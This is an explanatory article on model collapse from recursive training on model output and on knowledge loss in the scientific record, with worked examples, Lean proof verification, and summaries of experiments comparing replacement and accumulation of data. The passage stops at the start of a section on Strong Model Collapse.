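# Model collapse and knowledge loss: what AI-written papers and proofs do to AI models and to the scientific record

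## Two different harms from AI-written papers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce research papers and mathematical proofs in large numbers. Researchers fear two harms from this. The first is model collapse, the degradation of an AI model through recursive training, in which each new model is trained partly or wholly on the output of earlier models. The second is knowledge loss, a fall in what a research community can find, trust, understand or reuse in the scientific record, the body of papers, preprints, proofs, data and corrections that researchers search, cite and build on. Knowledge loss can happen whether or not AI models degrade.

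Large numbers of unchecked AI-written papers could cause both harms, so the two are easy to confuse. The volume is already a practical problem for publishers. arXiv, the largest site for unrefereed papers, recently capped individual submissions, and Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports that the cap intensified a debate about protecting the literature from low-quality AI output. But a remedy for one harm may do nothing for the other, because papers reach human readers and AI models by different routes.

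### How a result reaches readers

Many results in mathematics, physics and computer science first appear on a preprint server, a site such as arXiv that posts papers after light screening but before peer review. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have come to accept proofs, Fukui (2026) credits arXiv with letting researchers, from 1991 onward, circulate a result publicly and claim to have been first without a journal having accepted it.

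Authors can then submit the paper for peer review, in which an editor sends it to a few specialists, called referees. Fukui counts five questions that referees must answer at once: whether the argument is free of gaps, whether the paper proves what it claims, whether the result is important and new, whether other mathematicians can read and use it, and, indirectly through publication, who should get jobs, grants and prizes. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who writes as an outsider to mathematics and with AI help, but mathematicians themselves supply much of the evidence that referees check less than the public assumes. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, for example, thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed.

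A result is not yet useful to anyone when it is published. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, describes five stages that a solved problem goes through: someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up so that others can follow, the community digests and accepts it, and the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao thinks this last stage is the slowest and most valuable. He expects AI to speed up the early stages far more than the late ones, causing a backlog of proofs at each later stage, which he calls "proof indigestion".

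Referees were under strain before AI wrote any papers. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026), and the conference now needs more than 20,000 reviewers. Those figures count every submission, and the period starts two years before ChatGPT, so they show the load on reviewers but give little indication of how much of it comes from AI. *Hostages* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, concludes that preprints matter more if results come faster and peer review doesn't speed up.

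### How the same papers reach models

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

During training, an algorithm compares each of the model's predictions with the token that comes next in a real document. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 1 in 2 and about 6.9 for 1 in 1,000. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the training text (the corpus).

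Training averages over the data, so a phrase that occurs in ten thousand papers affects the model's parameters far more than a method that occurs in two. Minority methods, unusual results and seldom-stated facts make up the tail of the data. The model writes by drawing one token after another from its probabilities, so what is rare in the model is also rare in its output, and may be missing from any finite batch.

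Developers take much of their training text from the open web, including preprints. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe leading AI labs as training on growing, web-scale mixtures of real data and synthetic (model-generated) data. For mathematics, Tao says that the training data are "quite literally, the output of the canonicalization process", in which people work over a long time to turn first proofs into textbook theory. Mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts at a proof, and *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out that this leaves AI developers short of data on how research actually proceeds.

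Contamination is the presence of false or machine-made material in a training corpus or search index. For example, a preprint can enter a corpus before any referee has read it. If the preprint makes a false claim, the next model may learn it in a single round of training.

### What a proof assistant does

Mathematicians can check a proof with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most sciences have no such check. The author, or an AI model, rewrites the theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes a design in which people have to trust the kernel but not the proof, which may come from anyone or anything. People can also divide the work of a large proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a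 "blueprint" for the prime number theorem that maps every formal statement and how the statements depend on one another. Volunteers picked single goals from it to prove on weekends.

Lean's kernel exposed a gap in one of Fukui's own proofs. He had submitted a sixty-page argument that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it and suggested Lean. Lean verified the reductions, but Fukui could complete the last step only by adding a hypothesis that the manuscript had not proved. The manuscript had relied on certain polynomials not being squares, which is too weak because such polynomials can still take square values. For example, $t^2+1$ is not a square, but it equals 1 at $t=0$.

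A successful check has several parts. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spread. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

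- experts had vetted the formal statement, which belongs to Lean's public library, Mathlib;
- dozens of people had compiled the code;
- two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the library's statement;
- several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

Vetting the statement matters because Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formula means what people intend. Fukui recounts that an early formal version of the hypothesis depended on the arbitrary value Lean assigns to the zeta function at a point where the function is undefined. If that value had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false. None of the four grounds requires anyone to understand the proof. By Fukui's count, Lean fully resolves one of the referee's five questions, whether the proof has gaps, and partly resolves another, whether the paper proves what it claims.

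### Slop, and sound work that nobody reads

Slop is machine-generated text that people publish in quantity with little human checking. The lack of checking, rather than AI authorship alone, makes it slop. In *从“双头虾”到一万张鸟类贴纸，“AI泔水”正在污染知识*, an article for the Chinese outlet The Paper, 孔 and 王 (2026) note that Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, and stress that AI-made content need not be poor. The subtitle of American Scientist's *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (2026) uses the word "uncurated", which captures the difference well.

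Some checks are more thorough than others, though. 孔 and 王 describe a developer who used AI to draw stickers of 11,064 bird species and a second AI system to review them. He found wrong iris colours and hummingbirds with the long legs of a sparrow. Birdwatchers identify species by such details, so a check that misses these errors is of little use to them, however much computing it takes.

False slop, such as a paper with invented citations or a proof with a hidden gap, misleads whoever relies on it. Redundant slop may contain no error, but the tenth paper to restate a known result wastes the time of referees and people searching the literature. Correct work that no one has read is often not slop, since a proof assistant may have checked every line. Tao's example of work awaiting expert review is the Erdős problems database, a public collection of mathematical problems with dozens of AI-generated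 proof submissions. Many are likely to be correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and several submitters have said they are not qualified to do so. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a paper on AI-guided proofs, describes the aim as turning selected outputs into mathematics that people can check, teach, reuse and extend.

A false paper can do both harms, by misleading readers and by contaminating a training corpus. A verified proof that nobody reads is good training data but does almost nothing for people.

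### Four questions that tell the harms apart

For any reported harm one can ask what degrades, through which process, how anyone would measure it, and what would repair it.

| Question | Model collapse | Knowledge loss |
|---|---|---|
| What degrades? | A model's estimate of how real data are distributed | People's ability to find, trust, understand or reuse results |
| Through which process? | Recursive training | More papers than people can check and absorb; false entries; narrower searching; less human effort |
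| How would one measure it? | Loss on unseen real data, overall and in the tail; variety of output | Time to find a known result; share of claims that survive a check; share of results that someone can explain |
| What would repair it? | Retraining on real data, old or new; filtering | Refereeing, corrections, better search, exposition, teaching |

Measures of model collapse are better developed than measures of knowledge loss. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk (the expected loss over all real data) from tail risk (the expected loss on rare cases), because a model can get worse at rare cases while its population risk stays steady. They also count eight definitions of collapse in the literature, so a finding of "collapse" means little unless the reader knows which definition the paper uses.

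Knowledge loss has no such measure. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, holds that the product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. If that is right, the number of new theorems can rise while understanding declines. Tao comes closer to a test with a rule of thumb for publication: the authors should be able to give a clear, expert-level talk on their result.

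The two harms differ most in how they can be repaired. A developer who has kept the older data can throw away a collapsed model and train another. Retraining a model doesn't help a field whose specialists have stopped learning how its proofs work. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes how that could happen even with accurate AI, if people sharply cut their own effort once a machine meets their immediate needs.

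Researchers have used the term "knowledge collapse" for both harms, which has blurred the line between them. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) takes the term from Peterson, who in 2025 defined it as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) instead applies it to language models in recursive-training experiments.

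### Four cases

Either harm can occur without the other.

| | No knowledge loss | Knowledge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model collapse | A laboratory model decays while the archive stays intact | A model that forgets rare facts becomes the main way people search |
| No model collapse | People check AI results and absorb them | Sound results pile up unread |

The laboratory case is a 2023 experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, which Schaeffer and colleagues re-examine. The experimenters trained a small language model, OPT-125M, further on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. They tracked perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on test text. It rose, partly fell back, and settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's level. Later generations also began to produce text that the original model never would have. Schaeffer and colleagues deny that this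 counts as collapse under several of the eight definitions. Either way, the experiment left the Wikipedia articles unchanged, so their readers lost nothing.

An example of sound results piling up came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. That proof and some of the others came with Lean certificates. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently almost none of the results had yet been understood by any human. The model that found the proofs clearly worked well, so this was not a case of model decay. An unread theorem also takes nothing away from what mathematicians already understand, and they had only just begun to read these. Knowledge is lost if such releases keep arriving faster than people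 can read them, so that a specialist who needs a particular lemma cannot find it or cannot tell what it is useful for.

The two harms occur together only through a loop that includes people. Suppose recursive training has removed a model's knowledge of a method that only a handful of old papers describe. Researchers who use the model to search never find the method, so they neither use it nor write about it, and the next training corpus contains even less of it. Software that detects AI writing would not break this loop, because people can write up a model's content in their own words. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article unaided. There is only partial evidence that such a loop already operates. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a test on real usage data that found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after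 new GPT versions came out, but diversity rose in some periods.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials, caused neither harm. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions with vastly fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. The startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with an internal Claude model and announced it in November 2026. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admits that he has not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believes it because it has a Lean certificate and because human experts have gone over the argument and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition for anyone who wants to learn the proof.

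## How training on model output degrades a model

Researchers usually study model collapse in a replacement loop, in which each new data set replaces the one before it. The loop has four steps:

1. Fit a model to real data.
2. Draw a new data set from the model, usually the same size as the old one.
3. Discard the old data.
4. Fit a new model to the new data set, and return to step 2.

Once the real data are gone, a new model can learn about them only from the latest sample. If a feature is missing from that sample, the next model has nothing to learn it from. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) treats the loop as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Earlier data sets therefore affect future models only through the current one.

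AI developers keep their old data, and this changes the results a great deal. But the replacement loop is the simplest setting for seeing where the errors come from.

### Where the errors come from

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) gave model collapse its name. Its first version used the term "model dementia", which the researchers dropped after readers objected that it trivialised an illness. The preprint listed two sources of error. The Nature version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), lists three: sampling error, limited capacity and training error.

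Sampling error arises because a finite sample almost never matches its source exactly, and it vanishes only as the sample size goes to infinity. When Shumailov and colleagues drew ten million values from a bell curve with a mean of 0, the sample's mean was about 0.00025. The gap is tiny, but each round of training on model output adds another. They consider sampling the main source of error.

A model has limited capacity if no setting of its parameters reproduces the data. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit data with two humps, no matter how much data there is. By itself, this limit adds error only in the first model, because that model's output follows a single bell curve, which the second model can fit perfectly.

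Training error occurs when the training algorithm, or the loss it minimises, leads to slightly wrong parameters, even with unlimited data and a model that could represent them. It can push in the same direction every round, whereas sampling errors partly cancel. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves that a biased fitting method speeds up collapse for a broad class of simple models.

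The errors also interact. Extra capacity may help a model smooth out sampling noise, or it may let the model fit the noise and give high probability to examples that never occur in real data. In that case, the next model trains on those examples as if they were real.

The settings people use to draw text from a model cause further loss. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that common settings cut off the tail. One is temperature, which at 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives a common method odds of 9 to 1 over a rare one, the odds in its output at this temperature are 81 to 1. If the next model learns those odds and people sample from it at the same temperature, they become 6,561 to 1. Another setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens altogether. With top-p at 0.9, the rare method in this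 example would disappear in the first round. A larger sample doesn't help with either setting, because the loss isn't due to chance.

### A bell curve refitted 100 times

Sampling error is easiest to follow in a model with two parameters. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, described by its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Each round draws n = 100 values from the current curve, and the mean and variance of those values become the parameters of the next curve. The model can represent the original data exactly, and fitting adds no error of its own, so any degradation comes from sampling.

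Let $M_k$ and $V_k$ be the mean and variance after round $k$. Suresh and colleagues give the exact rule for the next round:

$$M_{k+1}\sim N\!\left(M_k,\ \frac{V_k}{n}\right),\qquad V_{k+1}\sim V_k\cdot\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

The first part means that the mean takes a random step, and that the steps are smaller when the sample is large or the curve is narrow. The second part multiplies the variance by a random factor. (The symbol $\chi^2_{n-1}$ stands for a chi-squared variable, the sum of $n-1$ squared draws from a standard bell curve.)

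The random factor is 1 on average, so the variance averaged over many runs stays the same. But the variance in a typical run shrinks, because the factors multiply. For example, if the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, its average is 1, but one round of each leaves 0.75 of the variance. In the Gaussian loop, the logarithm of the variance falls on average by about $1/(n-1)$ per round, which is 1/99 here. After 100 rounds the logarithm has fallen by about 1.01, and the typical variance, measured by the geometric mean, is about 0.36 of the original.

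About two in three individual runs end with between 0.09 and 1.5 times the original variance, and roughly a quarter end with more than they started with. In the average, the runs that gain variance balance the many that lose it.

When the variance falls to 0.36 of the original, values far from the mean become much rarer. Values more than two standard deviations from the mean make up about 4.6 percent of the original data. If the mean has not moved, the narrower curve produces values that far out only about 0.09 percent of the time, or about one-fiftieth as often.

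Meanwhile, the mean drifts. The expected square of each step is 1/100 of the original variance, and these expected squares add up because the steps are independent in direction. After 100 rounds, the expected squared drift equals the original variance, so the mean is off by about one original standard deviation (as a root mean square).

| Rounds | Typical variance | Variance averaged over runs | Expected squared drift of the mean |
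|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 1 | 10 |

All the figures are multiples of the original variance.

Drift and narrowing are separate failures. Drift makes a model's typical output wrong, and narrowing leaves too little variety in what it produces. Xu and colleagues analyse each separately. When they fix the variance and refit only the mean, the mean drifts while the curve keeps its width. If they instead fix the mean and refit only the variance, the curve stays centred but its width almost certainly shrinks to zero.

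Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, show that losing variance can limit drift. They draw each sample from a deliberately narrowed curve, as users do when they prefer safe, typical output. If each round uses 0.9 of the current variance, the average variance falls below one ten-thousandth of the original within 100 rounds. The expected squared drift is then only about a tenth of the original variance, because a narrow curve moves less in each round.

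In the best-known theorem on the subject, Shumailov and colleagues prove that in the Gaussian loop the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and that the expected distance from the true distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues split the squared distance into a part that comes from the mean and a part that comes from the spread. They show that only the mean's part grows without limit, so the vanishing variance does not cause the growth. They write that the spread's part goes to zero, which looks like a slip, since a width of zero still differs from the true width by one full standard deviation. But that part stays bounded, so their conclusion holds.

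Unlimited growth also applies only to the average across runs. In any single run, the steps get smaller as the variance shrinks, and the mean settles at some value. Suresh and colleagues plotted 25 runs with n = 100, and in each the standard deviation went towards zero while the mean settled at a different value. The average keeps growing because of increasingly rare runs in which the variance has become very large and the mean takes huge steps. Someone who trains one series of models will almost certainly see the distribution narrow and the mean drift by a limited amount.

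Larger samples slow both failures. If the variance is fixed at its original value, the expected squared drift is that variance times the sum of $1/n$ over all rounds, where $n$ is the sample size in each round. The sum stays finite if the sample grows fast enough, and Xu and colleagues prove that for unbiased fitting the growth must be faster than linear. For example, if the sample size is 100 times the square of the round number (100 values in round 1, 400 in round 2), the expected squared drift after 100 rounds is about 0.016 times the original variance. With 100 values in every round, it would equal the original variance. The growing sample, however, requires a million values in round 100.

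### How a rare fact drops out

Text consists of separate items, so variance is not the natural measure of what it loses. Suppose that a fact occurs in 1 of 1,000 texts. A model learns this share exactly and then writes 1,000 new texts. Each text lacks the fact with probability 0.999, so the probability that all of them lack it is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

A perfect model therefore has a 37 percent chance of losing the fact in one round. If that happens, the fact is missing from the next model's training data, and that model gives it a probability of zero. When each round's output replaces the earlier data, the fact never returns.

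If the fact gets through the first round, it faces the same risk again. According to a formula from Suresh and colleagues, it has about a 53 percent chance of disappearing within two rounds and an 84 percent chance within ten. A fact that occurs in 10 of the 1,000 texts is almost certain to get through the first round and has only about an 18 percent chance of disappearing within ten rounds. The number of rounds it takes to lose a fact is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data.

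The expected number of texts with the fact stays at one throughout, just as the average variance stays constant in the Gaussian loop. Since most runs lose the fact, the others must gain copies of it. When a one-in-a-thousand fact is still present after ten rounds, it occurs in about six texts on average. So the loop removes some rare items and makes others too common, purely by chance. A scientific method that only two groups use could disappear from a model's output while an equally obscure one becomes fairly standard there.

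Shumailov and colleagues show that if a model reproduces the frequencies in its sample, every text is certain to become the same once the loop runs long enough. Seddik and colleagues, in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), call this total collapse. The probability that a particular text is the one that remains equals its share of the original data. Rare facts disappear long before total collapse.

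Real language models give every token some probability rather than simply copying frequencies, so a model could in principle write a lost fact by accident. This doesn't help much, because without data the model is no more likely to write the true fact than a false one that resembles it. Models also generalise, and may reconstruct some facts from related ones that remain. The calculation fits best for arbitrary facts, such as a date or the name of an obscure lemma.

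Suresh and colleagues tested their formula on Wikipedia articles, using n-gram models, which count how often each word follows the few words before it. They ran the training loop with a million tokens per round. The number of distinct tokens remaining stayed close to what their formula predicts, even for models that look back over several words, which the theory does not strictly cover.

### The OPT-125M experiment

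An experiment with Meta's OPT-125M made model collapse famous. The model has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and the result is now mainly of historical interest, but people still cite it as evidence that language models collapse.

The first round of training, on real Wikipedia text, lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34, meaning it gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 34 (as a geometric mean). Shumailov and colleagues then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on these continuations. They produced nine generations this way and repeated the whole procedure five times with different random seeds.

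They ran the loop under two conditions:

- In the replacement condition they kept no original data, and each model made five passes over its training set.
- In the other condition they added a random 10 percent of the original data to each new generation, and each model made ten passes.

When model output replaced the real training data, Shumailov and colleagues found that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, meaning performance got worse. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*, gives a perplexity of 53 for the ninth generation, against 34 for the model trained on real text. With 10 percent real data, the degradation was minor. This suggests that a little real data helps a lot, but the number of training passes also differed, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from the real data.

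In the sample texts, the first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with loosely relevant and partly wrong sentences about revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Later generations produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, a sign that their output was narrowing. They also produced text that the first model would never have generated. The tail of the original distribution appeared to be shrinking while a new tail of errors grew.

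Much of the late output was repetitive, as in the jackrabbit example, so Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition alone explained the decline. They added a strong penalty for repeated phrases and ran the loop again. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, and they concluded that repetition was not the cause. This is weak evidence, because the penalty also damages the training data by forcing the model to choose unlikely words.

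Other details of the set-up make the result hard to apply to current models. Some probably made the decline look worse and others milder:

- The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. Like a low temperature, this removes rare text regardless of sample size.
- Real Wikipedia text remained in the loop as prompts, even when they kept none of it as training data. This may have held the later generations closer to the original subject matter.
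- Every generation started from a model that had already learned from a large body of real text. The researchers decided against training from scratch because of the cost.

Shumailov and colleagues were more cautious in their 2023 preprint than in the title of the later Nature paper. They wrote in the preprint's introduction that with this kind of further training "only early signs of model collapse can be detected". Collapse was much more complete in simpler models that they trained from scratch. A model made of two bell curves had lost the shape of its data by generation 50 and had shrunk almost to a point by generation 2,000. After only 20 generations, an image model for handwritten digits produced what looked like a blend of all ten digits.

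### Images

Alemohammad and colleagues ran the loop on stronger image generators and trained every generation from scratch, so their experiment tests recursive training better than the OPT experiment does. They used StyleGAN2 to generate faces and a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, to generate handwritten digits. They measured quality by how realistic the generated images were, and diversity by how much of the variety in the real images the generated ones covered.

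Both quality and diversity fell within five generations under replacement with unbiased sampling. Faint cross-hatched patterns on the faces became stronger with each generation. The researchers suspect that the network's architecture produces these patterns, which would make them a systematic error rather than a random one. The digits were illegible by generation ten.

With biased sampling, which favours typical images, the digits stayed readable, but by generation ten the model had almost stopped producing different versions of each one. The faces also lost variety faster than with unbiased sampling. This matches the Gaussian calculation, where narrower sampling reduces drift and speeds up the loss of variance.

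The biased case is probably closer to how AI-written papers reach the public, because authors choose the drafts that look best and their software often favours likely text. Each output of a model trained on such papers may look fine on its own, so the loss shows up only when someone compares many outputs.

### Eight definitions of collapse

The experiments above measure different things, all called model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues collected their eight definitions of the term from 28 papers, many of which never define it. The definitions fall into three families, the first of which uses population risk (the expected loss over all real data).

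| Family | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Loss on real data gets worse | Population risk rises quickly and catastrophically |
| | Population risk rises at all, compared with training on real data alone |
| | Population risk grows without limit over the rounds |
| The learned distribution changes shape | Variance shrinks towards zero |
| | Whole groups of real data disappear or blur together |
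| | Rare real data disappear |
| | The model produces data unlike any real data |
| Additional data become less useful | The loss falls with more data at a different rate than it would for real data |

Papers that use the word "catastrophic" often do not say how large a rise qualifies. The other definitions are clearer, but one experiment can meet some of them and not others. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of linear regression, a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In each round a researcher refits the weights to the previous model's predictions plus fresh random noise. Under replacement the weights drift and the loss grows without limit. But the amount of noise is fixed in advance, so variety does not shrink and no rare cases disappear. By their count, this loop meets four of the eight definitions of collapse.

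The OPT result also counts as model collapse under some definitions but not others. It qualifies if any increase in perplexity or any text unlike the real data is enough, but not if perplexity must grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues also deny that groups in the real data blurred together or that rare data disappeared.

Shumailov and colleagues interpret the growing share of highly probable text as a sign that the tail of rare data is thinning. A thinning tail would produce this pattern, but their interpretation is debatable. The perplexity figures are averages over the whole test set, so they cannot show whether it is right. A separate figure for the rarest passages of real text would have been much more informative.

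Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same plot. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained StyleGAN2 on a fixed set of real faces plus synthetic faces from every earlier generation, and measured the distance between generated and real images. Schaeffer and colleagues describe that distance as doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the model's decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), thought the plateau better supported the conclusion that accumulating data avoids collapse altogether.

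Schaeffer and colleagues say the groups disagree because one counted any increase as collapse and the other counted only growth without limit. (Schaeffer is also an author of the second paper, so he is not neutral.) That explanation is mostly right, but the groups also disagree about whether the distance from real data keeps growing. Alemohammad and colleagues' formal definition requires the expected distance to grow over the generations, so a curve that has levelled off would not meet it. Their plot covers only about six generations, too few to tell a plateau from slow growth. A longer run could settle that, but people could still disagree about whether a model has collapsed if its images are twice as far from real faces as before and no longer getting worse.

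## What happens when human-written data are kept

The replacement loop discards old data in every round, but the scientific record keeps it. Preprint servers retain their old papers, so AI-written papers are added to the human-written ones. Training sets have also grown. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading labs already hold web text from when human writing was still abundant.

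Researchers compare replacement with two other training regimes:

- Under accumulation, each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.
- With a fixed training budget, the pool of data grows as it does under accumulation, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) added the fixed budget in *Collapse or Thrive?* because computing power may not grow as fast as the supply of synthetic text.

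If nobody adds new human text, its share of the pool shrinks under accumulation too. With batches of equal size, that share is 1 in 11 after ten rounds and 1 in 101 after a hundred. But the amount of human text stays the same, which changes the outcome.

### Why the errors stop adding up

When each round's data replace the earlier data, every round adds a full-size sampling error. When the data accumulate instead, the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the training data, so its random error moves the model only $1/i$ as far and adds only $1/i^2$ as much to the expected squared error.

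Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked this out for linear regression. With $d$ inputs, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $T$ examples per round, the expected error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_n=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The fraction in front of the sum is the error of the first model, which trains on real data alone. Since $\pi^2/6$ is about 1.645, no later model's expected error is more than 64.5 percent above the first's. If each round's data replace the earlier data, the sum becomes $n$ and the error grows without limit.

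Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone might explain the difference. To check, the researchers examined a case where old data are discarded but each synthetic batch is as large as the accumulated pool would have been. The error then grows only logarithmically, but still without bound.

| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with growing batches | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
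| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

All the figures are multiples of the first model's error.

The refitted bell curve behaves in a similar way. Kazdan and colleagues prove that under accumulation with $n$ values per round, the expected variance settles at

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

times the original. For n = 100 this is about 0.984, and the expected squared drift of the mean settles at 0.016 of the original variance instead of growing without limit.

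These results describe averages over many runs. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), strengthens them to hold in individual runs with probability 1. In regression and in fitting a bell curve, collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or people keep the old data.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the study of this regime from simple models to exponential families, a large class of standard distributions that includes the bell curve. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) lets the share of real data fall to zero. It proves that, with high probability, every model stays close to the truth if the batches are large enough and a small change in parameters causes only a small change in the model. The required batch size grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

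Barzilai and Shamir also show that keeping the original data isn't always enough. They construct an artificial family of models in which the first model fits the real data almost perfectly but gives a tiny probability to a region with no real data, so there is a fair chance that at least one synthetic value lands there. The family also contains extremely narrow spikes. The second model can raise its likelihood enormously by placing a spike on that one stray value, which ruins the fit elsewhere even though half of its training data are real. Barzilai and Shamir doubt that such examples exist without abrupt changes like these spikes, and they think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. The counterexample is therefore weak evidence that language models will fail this way.

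### Experiments with accumulated data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier training data, the loss on held-out stories rose each round, and by the eighth round a model was producing nonsense such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed level or fell for every model size and both sampling temperatures they tried.

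These stories are a poor stand-in for the scientific record. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, so even the "real" data in this experiment are synthetic. Kindergarten stories also contain few rare facts that a model could lose.

The image experiment, in which the researchers trained a series of image models on celebrity photographs, gives more evidence about the tail. The error rose with accumulation, but much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to have disappeared. A model can therefore avoid a large rise in average error and still lose minor features of its data.

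Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) larger language models, Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples per round. Replacement again raised the loss, and accumulation avoided this. They also tested the fixed training budget in five settings, from bell curves to language models. With this budget, the loss was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

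### The rare fact under accumulation

In the earlier example, a fact that occurs in 1 of 1,000 texts had an 84 percent chance of disappearing within ten rounds when 1,000 new texts replaced the old ones each round. If the texts accumulate instead, the fact cannot disappear from the corpus, because the original text is still there. The chance that no model repeats it in ten rounds is about 5 percent, and even then it remains in 1 of 11,000 texts.

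The fact can still become rarer, with about a 30 percent chance that after ten rounds it is less than half as common as at the start. In other runs it becomes more common, since its average share stays at 1 in 1,000. Later rounds change the share less because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool.

Accumulation gives much less protection if the models systematically leave out rare material, as they do at low temperatures. If no model ever writes the fact, it occurs in 1 of 11,000 texts after ten rounds and 1 of 101,000 after a hundred, in every run. A reader can still find the text by searching the archive, but it makes up a smaller and smaller share of the data used to train new models.

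If each model trains on only 1,000 texts, the chance that the fact is among them falls to 1 in 11 after ten such rounds. The fact stays in the pool, however, so the next model could still be trained on it. A developer could also choose old texts more often than random sampling would.

### How a small synthetic share can flatten progress

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the results above. It reports that synthetic data can cause collapse even when they make up as little as 1 percent of the training set. Collapse here means that larger and larger training sets stop improving the model.

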